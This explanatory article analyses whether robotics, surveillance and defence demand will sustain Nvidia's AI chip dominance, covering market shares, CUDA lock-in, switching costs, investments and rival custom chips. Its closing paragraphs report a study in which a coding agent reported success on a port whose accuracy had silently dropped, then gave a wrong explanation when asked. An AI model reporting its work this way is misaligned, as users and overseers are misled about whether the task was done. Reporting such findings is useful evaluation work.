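# Nvidia's dominance in AI chips: whether demand from robotics, surveillance and defence will sustain it

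## AI chips and Nvidia's share of the market

Nvidia is an American company that designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and its chips provide more than half of the computing power used for AI. It began in 1993 by making graphics chips for video games. Its main customers are now the owners of data centres, buildings full of networked computers where companies develop AI models and answer users' requests. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports second-quarter 2026 sales of $87.4 billion for servers containing graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia is best known for. That was more than half of all spending on servers.

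Nvidia also sells small computers that run AI inside robots, cameras and drones. Analysts disagree about whether these markets, and wider demand for AI in surveillance and defence, will bring the company much new income or make it harder to displace. The answer depends partly on how strong its position already is, and estimates of its market share range from about 60% to more than 90%.

### What the chips do

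Every server has a central processing unit (CPU), which can carry out any kind of instruction but only a few at a time. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work at the same time. Nvidia introduced its first GPU in 1999 to draw images, which requires much the same calculation for each of a million pixels.

Neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI, happen to need the same kind of work. Most of it is multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 produces a million results, each a sum of a thousand products, and none depends on another. A CPU computes them in small batches, while a GPU computes thousands at once. Sastry, Heim and colleagues trace the start of the present era of AI, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for this purpose (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

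The term "AI accelerator" covers both GPUs and custom chips, which large buyers design for their own use. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best-known custom chip.

Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce that error. For a leading model this takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and Sastry and colleagues call training the most compute-intensive part of development. Inference runs the finished model, computing an output for each new input without changing the weights. A single request takes very little computation compared with training, but the operator of a popular model runs many copies to handle requests all day.

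Inference can also happen far from any data centre. A walking robot that is losing its balance cannot wait for a reply from a distant server, so it carries its own chip. Inference is therefore the most important job for AI chips in robots, cameras and weapons, and it is also the job with the most challengers. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, cites a count by Jon Peddie Research of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, many of them for inference. In the data centre, at least, these challengers have not yet had much effect. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that Nvidia's lead was spreading from training into inference.

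### Data-centre chips and edge modules

An edge module is a small, low-power computer that runs AI inside a machine. It differs from a data-centre accelerator mostly in scale.

The B300 is a data-centre GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists its power draw as 1,400 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and estimates that buyers pay about $43,000 for one. It has roughly two and a half times the computing power of the H100, the Nvidia chip that most AI companies used in 2023 and 2024.

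The Jetson T5000 belongs to Thor, the high-end line of Nvidia's Jetson edge modules. Nvidia launched it in August 2025 with a maximum power draw of 130 watts and a price of $2,999 each for customers ordering a thousand. The advertised speed of 2,070 trillion operations a second assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity, a technique that skips zeros. Halving the figure once for each assumption leaves a little over 500 trillion ordinary 8-bit operations a second, about a quarter of the speed of an H100 or a tenth of that of a B300.

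The module offers about a tenth of the B300's computing power for about a tenth of the electricity and a fourteenth of the price, so its computing power per watt and per dollar is no worse. The B300's higher price also buys memory that delivers data about thirty times faster, and links that join many chips into one machine. A robot has little use for the links. But Nvidia must sell about fourteen of its best robot modules to match the revenue from one B300.

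### CUDA

CUDA is the software programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips. It is free to download, and Nvidia has developed it since the 2000s. Nvidia says more than seven million developers use it.

Code written for CUDA does not run unchanged on other chips. A programmer writes a function, called a kernel, that thousands of the GPU's units execute in parallel. Nvidia's compiler turns the kernel into Nvidia's own instruction format, and a driver then translates that for the particular chip. AMD and Google chips execute different instructions, so they cannot run the compiled program. The source code can be recompiled with other tools, and AMD offers one that converts much of it automatically. But the code usually calls Nvidia's libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines for common operations, and each call needs an equivalent on the new chip. Programmers also tune kernels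 to the hardware. Nvidia's chips, for instance, run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs have used groups of 64. A kernel that depends on groups of 32 may run slowly or give wrong results on those AMD GPUs until someone rewrites it.

Koh (2026) writes in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* that a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia, and that leaving is a hassle even if a rival's hardware is cheaper or faster. This is true of firms that have written many kernels of their own, and switching is hardest for those that have optimised their code most for Nvidia's hardware. But it overstates the problem for most AI developers, who never write CUDA directly. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls CUDA underneath and also has versions for AMD's and Google's chips, so they may be able to move an ordinary model with modest changes.

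### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and server makers assemble the finished machines. Sastry and colleagues say that a small number of firms dominate design, advanced lithography and fabrication. Nvidia's competitors therefore need production capacity at TSMC as well as a good design. TSMC also makes the custom chips of all five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia has used its long relationship with TSMC to lock in advanced production capacity.

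### What share Nvidia holds

The highest figures for Nvidia's market share come from competition cases. In 2019 Nvidia asked the European Commission to clear its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment for data centres, and the Commission had to decide which products compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia argued for a broad market covering all data-centre processors, including CPUs and Google's TPU, in which its share would be smaller.

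In *Case M.9424* (2019), the European Commission rejected the argument after asking customers. Every customer that answered the question had bought Nvidia's GPUs for all the GPU servers it acquired between 2017 and 2019, and had either ruled out alternatives or considered only AMD's GPUs. Most said they would not rent time on a cloud company's own chips, such as the TPU, even if GPUs became more expensive. Based on the evidence it gathered, the Commission also found that custom chips typically served one customer and a narrow range of tasks. It therefore defined a market for discrete data-centre GPUs, which are separate chips rather than part of a larger processor. Nvidia's share of that market was between 90% and 100% in each year from 2016 to 2018, and AMD's was at most 5% in 2016 and 2017.

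In 2024 the European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software schedules work across GPUs, and found that Nvidia "likely holds a dominant position" in discrete data-centre GPUs, according to ICT Business' *EC Approved Acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*. The newest estimate of Nvidia's share of that market, more than 90% as of 2026, comes from *Nvidia’s Investment Boom* by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches corporate power.

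Custom chips have become more important since 2019. Epoch AI found that Google, using its own TPUs, held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. A market share figure that excludes custom chips therefore omits much of what the largest owner uses. The Commission's old reason for excluding them is also weaker now that Google sells TPUs to other companies.

To count custom chips alongside GPUs, one needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the H100-equivalent. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips. The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Adding up its entries for the third quarter of 2025, the last that is complete in the January 2026 version, produces very different shares from the same set of chips:

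| What the share counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Number of chips, all five companies | 38% |
| Computing power, all five companies | 61% |
| Estimated purchase cost, all five companies | 77% |
| Computing power, Nvidia and AMD only | 92% |

Nvidia's share is relatively low by number of chips because each of its chips is powerful, while Google and Amazon install large numbers of weaker ones. Its share is higher by cost because its customers pay a large margin, while Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays its suppliers. The cost per H100-equivalent is about $17,000 for a B300 and $4,400 for the TPU v6e, the version Google was installing in the greatest numbers. In the last row, which is close to the Commission's definition, Nvidia has the familiar share of over 90%.

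These are estimates, and Epoch AI's error ranges mostly span a factor of two. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon and leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. A chip's peak speed on paper can also differ from its speed in use. Still, newer figures for computing power are similar. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia 65.5% of the computing power that the same five companies shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025, followed by Google at about 22%. The most recent figure, in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), is "about three-fifths".

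Press reports often give Nvidia's share of "AI chips" or "AI accelerators" without saying which chips they count. In November 2026 Koh cited industry estimates of around 80% of high-end data-centre chips; in August 虎嗅网 had put Nvidia at about 90% of AI accelerators. The 90% figure is plausible for chips on open sale but too high if Google's and Amazon's own chips are included. Share can also be measured by servers. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that machines with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026, which leaves about 72% for Nvidia and everyone else.

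In 2019 the Commission treated the market as worldwide, because customers everywhere bought on much the same terms. That is no longer true of China, where US export controls (laws that require a licence to send certain technology abroad) keep out Nvidia's most advanced chips. Nvidia supplied 55% of the roughly four million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, and Chinese companies supplied nearly 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

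All of these figures cover data centres, not the edge modules inside robots, cameras and drones. The Commission's method suggests that edge modules are a separate market. It put gaming and data-centre GPUs in separate markets even though they share an architecture, partly because Nvidia's licence terms bar customers from using gaming cards in data centres. It also noted that Nvidia sells different product lines for cars. Someone choosing a computer for a drone would compare a Jetson with other low-power computers, such as Qualcomm's, and would not consider a 1,400-watt B300, so Nvidia's share of the edge market has to be measured separately.

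## The case that these markets will entrench the leading vendor

Nvidia's executives expect AI to spread from data centres into factories, vehicles and robots, and most of it to run on Nvidia's chips. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that complete systems and CUDA together let the company "extend AI into markets a single chip alone can never reach". Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive, had said in a March announcement that "every industrial company will become a robotics company" (Nvidia, 2026). The announcement listed ABB Robotics, FANUC, KUKA and other robot makers as users of Nvidia's platform.

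Some of Nvidia's critics make much the same prediction and find it alarming. Megan Kirkwood, a fellow at the online publication Tech Policy Press, argues in *Considering Nvidia's Partnerships Push in Bid for Dominance* (2025) that Nvidia is expanding into every layer of AI technology, from networking to finished models, and across industries such as cars and robotics. Kirkwood believes this gives Nvidia "incredible leverage" over the industries that depend on it. SOMO calls the company a "gatekeeper of the AI boom".

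Both sides draw on the history of CUDA, which *Examining the Source of Nvidia's Power in the AI Industry* (Kirkwood, 2025) tells in detail. Nvidia launched CUDA in 2006 with no clear path to profit. Six years later AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won an image-recognition contest by a huge margin, and researchers everywhere copied the method. From then on, each developer who wrote code and shared knowledge for CUDA made it more useful to the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, says Nvidia is now repeating this strategy in robotics.

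Kirkwood's history also describes an early failure by Nvidia to establish a standard. Nvidia's first chip, in 1995, came with the company's own standard for game developers. Microsoft, which developers already worked with, then built a rival standard into its PCs. Developers adopted Microsoft's standard despite Nvidia's head start, and Nvidia nearly went bankrupt.

The new markets could strengthen Nvidia's position in five ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

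### New buyers

Hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. They also design custom chips. Fortune reports that Huang considers it dangerous to rely so heavily on a few very powerful buyers. A source who works on AI infrastructure told the magazine that Nvidia fears its chips will become commodities, as CPUs did, which would weaken its bargaining power and cause its large margins to collapse.

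New customers reduce this danger because they may keep buying when hyperscalers cut back, and because most of them cannot threaten to design their own chips. Huang told investors that buyers outside the hyperscalers "don't buy custom chips" and need someone to build the whole system for them. Nvidia reports these buyers as a separate segment, which includes manufacturers and other large firms, government-backed AI projects, and neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that rent out GPUs. It also includes "air-gapped" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks and suit military and intelligence work. The segment brought in $40 billion in the July quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

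Researchers at the AI Now Institute, whom Kirkwood quotes, describe Nvidia's sales to governments as a hedge against a slump in demand from hyperscalers. In robotics and vehicles, Nvidia also avoids having to depend on one company's success. Fortune (2026) notes that Nvidia has spent a decade on hardware, software and simulation for robots and self-driving vehicles without trying to build its own. Parekh says its customers include both Tesla and Waymo, which compete in self-driving taxis.

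But Nvidia's income is less diversified than it looks from the segment figures. Kress said that hyperscalers rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own data centres, so some of the $40 billion is hyperscaler demand. Nearly all of the rest also comes from data centres. Robots, cars and drones bring in about $10 billion a year, compared with total revenue of $303 billion in the four quarters to July, according to Skykiwi's *Nvidia Wants To Run The World's Robots. China Is An Eager Customer* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. If hyperscalers cut their purchases by a fifth, Nvidia would lose about $10 billion in a single quarter. Huang expects annual revenue from robots, cars and drones to grow tenfold within a decade, to about $100 billion, which would still be less than the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October 2026.

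The next downturn in cloud spending will test this mechanism. If sales to governments, manufacturers and robot makers fall at the same time and by a similar proportion, the new buyers will not have made Nvidia's income more stable.

### Shared design costs

Designing a leading AI chip and its software costs billions of dollars before the first sale. A company that can use the same design in several markets has an advantage over one that must recover the whole cost in a single market. Economists call this an economy of scope, which exists when one firm can make two products for less than two separate firms could make one each.

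Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia spends $4 billion on a chip architecture and software for data centres, and another $200 million to adapt them for robots. A newcomer that sells only robot modules needs a simpler design, but still spends $1 billion. If each sells 500,000 modules, Nvidia has spent $400 per module on the adaptation, and the newcomer has spent $2,000 per module on its design. Nvidia could charge far less than the newcomer and still make a profit.

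Nvidia's actual robotics and data-centre products do share a design. Nvidia describes Jetson Thor, its computer for robots, as Blackwell-powered, so its GPU belongs to the same generation as the B300 data-centre chip. Nvidia's spending also suggests that a robotics business the size of its own could not pay for this design work alone. Its operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, almost as much as its annual revenue from robots, cars and drones.

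Software may matter more than the chip in these markets. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) argues that Nvidia's protection has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips rather than the chips themselves. Kirkwood cites Amba Kak and Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, who make the related point that Nvidia's size lets it pay for industry-specific software libraries, each of which gives customers in that industry another reason to stay.

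The advantage has limits. A robot module needs its own processor cores, camera connections and safety features, so Nvidia cannot simply shrink a data-centre chip. Other firms also have economies of scope. Qualcomm can spread the cost of its low-power designs over an enormous number of phones, which have more in common with robots than data centres do. Sharing parts with a larger market can also hurt the smaller one. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales at least until early 2028, and it describes memory prices as extreme. While parts are scarce, it will be tempted to use them in data centres, where they earn the most.

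This mechanism would not hold if firms that sell only edge chips could profitably match Jetson's performance and price. It would also fail if Nvidia had to develop a separate architecture for robots, because there would then be little cost to share.

### Training and running models on the same vendor's chips

Developing a robot takes computing in three places, and Nvidia sells a computer for each (Nvidia, 2024). The developer first trains a model on data-centre servers. The model then controls a simulated robot on a second set of servers, where it can fall thousands of times without damage. The finished model runs on a Jetson Thor inside the real robot. When the model handles a situation badly in use, the developer retrains it on the recordings and sends out an update. A robot sale can therefore lead to more data-centre sales, and a developer who already trains on Nvidia's servers has a reason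 to choose Jetson.

Nvidia encourages this by giving away some of the software. Its Cosmos models generate artificial video and other training data for robots and cars. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia trained them on 20 million hours of real driving and robotics video, far more than a start-up could collect. FieldAI and Skild AI, which develop general-purpose control models for robots, use Cosmos to generate data and Nvidia's Isaac software to test the results in simulation, according to The Robot Report. Researchers at Imperial College London find the same mix of open-source and proprietary software throughout Nvidia's business, and say the company used it skilfully to build its dominant position.

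The best evidence for the mechanism is a deal with Amazon. Kress announced in August that Amazon would adopt Nvidia's simulation software, Cosmos, Isaac and Jetson for its warehouse robots, as part of an agreement that also covered two million more data-centre GPUs. Amazon designs its own AI chips and has more engineers than almost any robot maker, so it should be among the customers least dependent on Nvidia. Carmakers are another example. Kress said the car industry spent $8 billion in twelve months on Nvidia systems for its own premises, and much of it was probably for training driving software.

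Still, engineers can convert a trained model to run on a different chip from the one it was trained on, although they may have to replace unsupported operations and check that the robot still behaves correctly. In 2019, Tesla replaced Nvidia's computers in its cars with a chip of its own, but it continued to buy Nvidia GPUs for training. Nvidia kept the data-centre sales, which were the more valuable part of Tesla's business, but they did not protect its sales in the car.

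Comparing robot makers that train on Nvidia's chips with similar firms that train on Google's or AMD's would test this mechanism. If both groups choose Jetson equally often, training and deployment are separate decisions, and success in one market does little for Nvidia in the other.

### Long product lives and safety approval

Replacing the computer in a factory robot or a military drone is harder than adding a different brand of server to a data centre, because engineers have designed the machine's power supply, cooling, sensors and software around that computer. If the machine can injure someone, the manufacturer must also reopen its safety case. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, requires a manufacturer that modifies an approved system to analyse the effects of the change and repeat the affected tests, and a new main processor affects a great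 many of them.

Nvidia has begun to sell products for this stage too. Verdict lists Halos for Robotics, part of Nvidia's range of safety technology, among the company's recent launches. If a manufacturer bases its safety case on such a product, it will have to replace part of that case when it changes chips.

The decision to switch comes down to a simple condition. A rival wins an existing customer only if

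**saving per unit × number of units > cost of porting software + cost of repeating approval**

The saving per unit is the difference in price between two modules that do the job equally well, plus any saving in electricity or other parts. The number of units includes only machines the customer has yet to build. Porting means making the existing software work on the new chip, including all the testing. Kak and West expect the cost of switching to be at least moderately high even if rivals match Nvidia's software, because teams would still have to learn the new software and convert their work.

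The numbers in this example are invented. Nvidia's module costs $3,000 and a rival's equivalent costs $2,400. One robot maker plans to build another 2,000 robots of its current model, and a larger one plans to build 50,000. Switching to the rival's module would cost the larger maker three times as much, because it has more software to port and sells in more countries.

| Invented example | Small robot maker | Large robot maker |
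|---|---|---|
| Saving per robot | $600 | $600 |
| Robots still to build | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Total saving | $1.2 million | $30 million |
| Porting software | $2 million | $6 million |
| Repeating approval | $1 million | $3 million |
| Total cost of switching | $3 million | $9 million |
| Decision | Stay with Nvidia | Switch |
| Saving per robot needed to switch | $1,500 | $180 |

The small company stays with Nvidia even though the rival's module is 20% cheaper. Nvidia could raise its price to $3,900 before the small company had reason to switch. To keep the large company, it would have to cut its price by $420, to $2,580. Switching costs therefore do more to help Nvidia keep customers that buy little, and it would find it much harder to keep a robot industry with a few giant manufacturers than one with thousands of small ones. The data-centre market already follows this pattern, since the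 largest buyers are the ones with custom chips.

Long product lives can help or hurt Nvidia. If a robot stays in service for fifteen years, its maker has a reason not to switch chips, because it would then have to support two kinds of computer. But switching becomes more attractive if the model also stays in production that long, because the maker would save money on many more units.

Lock-in is also weakest when a company designs a new model. The new robot needs approval whichever chip is inside it, so approval adds nothing to the cost of switching. Much of the software may need rewriting anyway. If the small company's extra porting cost fell to $1 million, its saving of $1.2 million would justify switching. A rival could also offer to do the porting itself, as chip companies often do for customers they badly want.

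This mechanism has the least evidence of the five. It is plausible, but neither Kirkwood nor SOMO examines how often makers of robots, cameras or weapons change chips, or what it costs them. Records of approved products could settle the matter. If manufacturers regularly switch to another vendor's processor while a model is still in production, approval is not much of a barrier. If they switch only between models, approval protects Nvidia for one product generation at a time.

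### Investments in customers and importance to governments

Nvidia earns more than it can easily spend on its own business, and it has put much of the surplus into other AI companies. SOMO counted 283 funding rounds, involving 241 companies, in which Nvidia took part between 2021 and 2025. In about 250 of those rounds, investors received only equity. Nvidia invested four times each in Cohere and Perplexity and three times in Mistral AI, all developers of AI models or services.

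Nvidia's investment programme also includes robot companies. Parekh lists its stakes in Figure, which makes humanoid robots, and in the German firm Neura Robotics, which raised up to $1.4 billion in 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Amazon. Nvidia has also invested in Skild AI and FieldAI, which both use its simulation software. In August it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

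An investment can lead to chip sales in several steps. A start-up receives money, and often free training and development tools through a programme called Nvidia Inception. Its engineers learn Nvidia's software and build the first product with it. As the company grows, it spends much of its capital on computing, and by then its existing software makes Nvidia the easiest choice. Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London whom Kirkwood cites, says investors can also steer a start-up's research and keep it from becoming a direct competitor.

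Some of Nvidia's investments in AI developers include a commitment to use its chips. In 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy Nvidia systems; Nvidia reportedly reduced the amount to $30 billion in March 2026. Kirkwood describes a $10 billion investment in Anthropic, which had mostly used Amazon's and Google's chips but agreed in return to use new Nvidia chips. By August, Kress put Nvidia's total investment in leading AI developers at nearly $50 billion.

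Nvidia has extended this support to the companies that own data centres. Under an arrangement that Kress described in August, it promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity if nobody else rents it. The guarantee helps the neocloud borrow, the neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia receives a share of rental income above a set level. Axios' *Nvidia almighty* (2026) calls Nvidia the industry's "supplier, banker and kingmaker" and cites an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that Nvidia is involved in more than $750 billion of investments, financing deals and partnerships.

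Critics call this circular because some of Nvidia's revenue begins as its own money. Kress replied that demand is real and the risk limited, since another customer could use the chips if one failed to pay. That answer is good if a single AI company gets into trouble but weaker in a general downturn, when many owners would be seeking new users for their chips at once. Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers that rely on its financial support, so its investments may add to the instability that new buyers are supposed to reduce.

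SOMO also found that Nvidia had invested in potential rivals and their suppliers. Nvidia put $5 billion into Intel and $2 billion into Synopsys, whose software other firms use to design chips. In December 2025 it licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up with a specialised inference chip, and hired its founder and other key staff. Nvidia recorded the deal at about $17 billion, although Groq's most recent valuation was $6.9 billion. Eight months later Nvidia had a system based on Groq's design in full production. The system supplements Nvidia's GPUs, which customers might otherwise have used Groq's technology to replace.

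SOMO's counts do not show how much all this changes customers' behaviour. Nvidia tends to invest in the most promising start-ups, and most of those would probably have bought its chips anyway. The largest recipients have also pursued alternatives. OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño, which it says outperforms Nvidia's hardware on some tasks, and an analyst on the August call pointed out that Anthropic is designing one too. Huang replied that both would remain customers for a very long time. Nvidia's investments may therefore have secured large orders but not exclusivity. To show that they entrench Nvidia, one would have to find that the companies it funded adopt other vendors' chips more slowly than similar companies it did not fund.

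Governments can become dependent in a similar way. Nvidia's sales for national AI projects more than tripled in the year to July 2026, mostly through regional neoclouds, and its partners include Noetra, Japan's national AI company. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, asks whether countries that rely on Nvidia for their AI plans will still pursue competition cases against it, and warns of an "enduring shield" against regulation. A ministry that needs early access to scarce chips has a reason to avoid a dispute with the supplier. But Kirkwood gives no example of a government that dropped a case to protect its supply, and dependence could equally make governments more eager to regulate Nvidia or pay for alternatives. If a country with large Nvidia-based projects imposed a costly penalty on the company, or moved its next project to another vendor, that would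 show that dependence protects Nvidia less than Kirkwood fears.

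## The case that these markets will not protect the leading vendor

Nvidia's largest customers are becoming its most serious competitors. Broadcom, which helps Google, OpenAI and Meta turn their own designs into working AI chips, expects its AI chip revenue to reach $230 billion in its 2028 financial year. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September that a chip developed for a company's own language models "will outperform any GPU", according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Tan has a commercial interest in this claim, but SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, also thinks Google's TPUs deliver more performance than Nvidia's GPUs per dollar of total ownership cost.

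If this case is right, demand for chips in robots, cameras and weapons cannot protect Nvidia, because its future will depend on a few giant data-centre customers. Nvidia may also struggle to keep these newer markets, because small devices suit specialised chips, moving software off CUDA is getting easier, and some governments would rather buy from companies in their own country.

### Custom chips in the data centre

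Google has the largest custom chip programme. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to that of two million H100s. Each TPU therefore averages the computing power of 2.5 H100s, about the same as a B300, so Google no longer has to install more chips to compensate for weaker ones.

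Google used to only rent out time on TPUs in its own data centres, but it now sells the chips too. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) reports nearly 100 TPU customers. Parekh reports that Anthropic's share prospectus ties about $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs, that OpenAI plans to buy them, and that Oracle will be the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them.

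AI companies now measure such orders by the electrical power the chips will draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt can run several hundred thousand leading chips. Broadcom plans to deliver one gigawatt of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and another five in 2027, and 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip in 2027. Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year, to $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended in early August, and custom accelerators made up 73% of it.

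Amazon's chip business has passed an annual run rate of $25 billion and is growing by more than 100% a year (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). That figure includes general-purpose processors as well as Trainium, its AI accelerator. Amazon also plans to sell Trainium to outside data centres. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes that owning the chip gives Amazon "structural cost advantages" over other cloud companies (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

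Companies that want an alternative to Nvidia but don't want to design a chip can also buy GPUs from AMD. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years. Like Nvidia, AMD used its finances to win the customer, giving OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing if OpenAI and AMD's share price each met certain targets.

Nvidia's AI business is still much larger than Broadcom's. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to October, up 21% from the previous quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). The increase alone, about $19 billion, exceeded Broadcom's AI revenue for its latest quarter. Broadcom expects about $115 billion from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, roughly equal to Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to October. But revenue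 understates the challenge to Nvidia, because a dollar spent on TPUs buys far more computing power than one spent on Nvidia's GPUs.

Companies with custom chips also keep buying from Nvidia. Google rents out Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, and Meta plans to install more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason not to rely completely on Google, because it competes with them in AI models. Google's supply is also limited because it still keeps most of its TPUs for itself, as Ghoshal (2026) notes in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. In *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, Shilov (2026) cites an analyst who thinks Google could overtake Nvidia by number of chips within two years. Shilov considers this "not necessarily a problem for Nvidia".

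None of this shows that Nvidia's customers prefer its chips. While chips are scarce, a cloud company will buy Nvidia's and build its own as well. Customers' preferences will be easier to judge when supply catches up with demand, which Nvidia does not expect before early 2028.

Tan's performance claims are also inconclusive. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom says that Google's TPU 8i at least matches Nvidia's Vera Rubin, and that OpenAI's private chip, Jalapeño, beats Nvidia's previous generation at inference. Nvidia replies that it came first in every training test of MLPerf, the industry's main benchmark. But companies choose whether to enter MLPerf, and it does not test OpenAI's private models on Jalapeño.

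Custom chips could also reduce Nvidia's profits without taking many of its sales. SemiAnalysis argues that a customer benefits from TPUs before using any, because a credible alternative helps it negotiate with Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the October quarter, and it expects 71% to 72% in the next. Expensive memory might explain the whole drop. If the margin stays down after memory gets cheaper, competition will be the more likely cause.

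This is the best of the four arguments, since robots, cars and drones bring in so little beside the hyperscalers.

### Small devices and specialised chips

Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's chip business, says the future lies in specialisation, according to *谷歌(GOOGL.US)TPU一年扩容至四款，剑指英伟达！机构预计2028年相关销售额将突破1350亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Google used to release one TPU every two years. In 2026 it introduced four, each for a different kind of work. Vahdat was talking about data centres, but his reasoning applies even more strongly to small devices.

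A GPU can run almost any calculation, but this flexibility uses energy because the chip has to fetch and decode instructions, schedule thousands of threads, and move intermediate results to and from memory. A chip built for one type of neural network can leave out much of this machinery and send each result straight to the unit that uses it next. The GPU's extra energy use adds to a data centre's electricity bill, and in a battery-powered robot it also reduces the working time between charges. At its maximum of 130 watts, a Jetson T5000 would drain a robot's one-kilowatt-hour battery in less than eight hours even if the motors never moved. A 30-watt chip would use about a quarter of the charge in that time.

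A $100 camera cannot contain a $3,000 computer, and it only needs to recognise people, faces or number plates. Specialist chipmakers can meet this demand by selling one cheap design to many camera brands.

The argument is weaker for machines whose task keeps changing. A specialised chip typically takes two or three years to design and manufacture, and developers of general-purpose robots may replace their control model several times in that period. Many early edge accelerators suited the image-recognition networks of the 2010s. When developers moved to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, these accelerators ran them poorly or not at all, while GPUs needed only new software.

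Whether a custom chip is worth designing also depends on how many products the company sells. Suppose a robot maker could save $1,000 per robot with its own chip, which costs $100 million to design. It would have to build 100,000 robots to recover the money. A large carmaker could easily sell that many vehicles, but few robot makers could sell that many robots. Specialised chips therefore threaten Nvidia most in products that sell in the millions and do one thing, such as cameras, and less in robots that sell in the thousands and have to learn new tasks.

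### Moving software off CUDA

PyTorch already hides CUDA from most AI developers, and Google and its partners are trying to make it unnecessary for them to know which chip they are using. In October 2026 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch programs treat a TPU as an ordinary device. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta, which created PyTorch, now uses this software to answer users' requests on TPUs, mostly without rewriting its models.

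AI can do much of the remaining work. For *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) chose ten of 148 published PyTorch research projects to cover different kinds of difficulty. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move each project from a small Nvidia GPU to a Google TPU. The researchers then checked the results themselves by comparing full runs of the original program on the GPU and the new one on the TPU. A move succeeded if the project's main finding still held. If the original code had failed to reproduce the finding on the GPU, the TPU only had to match the GPU.

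Eight of the ten moves succeeded. The median project cost $9.74 in AI charges and took under two hours of the agent's time, although people had to step in 2.4 times on average. Of the nine programs that ran to completion, five were faster on the TPU and four were slower. Only three met all three conditions of being successful, faster and cheaper. In a separate test, TorchTPU trained a small language model 1.86 times as fast as the GPU and at 25% lower cost, with almost the same accuracy. The agent added three files and did not have to edit the original ones.

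Fifty-three of the agent's 70 attempts failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. The worst failure happened when the researchers spread a project over four TPU chips. Training software usually limits the size of each adjustment to the model, so that one odd batch of data cannot do much damage. An old library applied this limit to each chip's results before combining them, when it should have applied it once afterwards. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, but the model's accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%. When the researchers asked why, the agent gave the wrong explanation.

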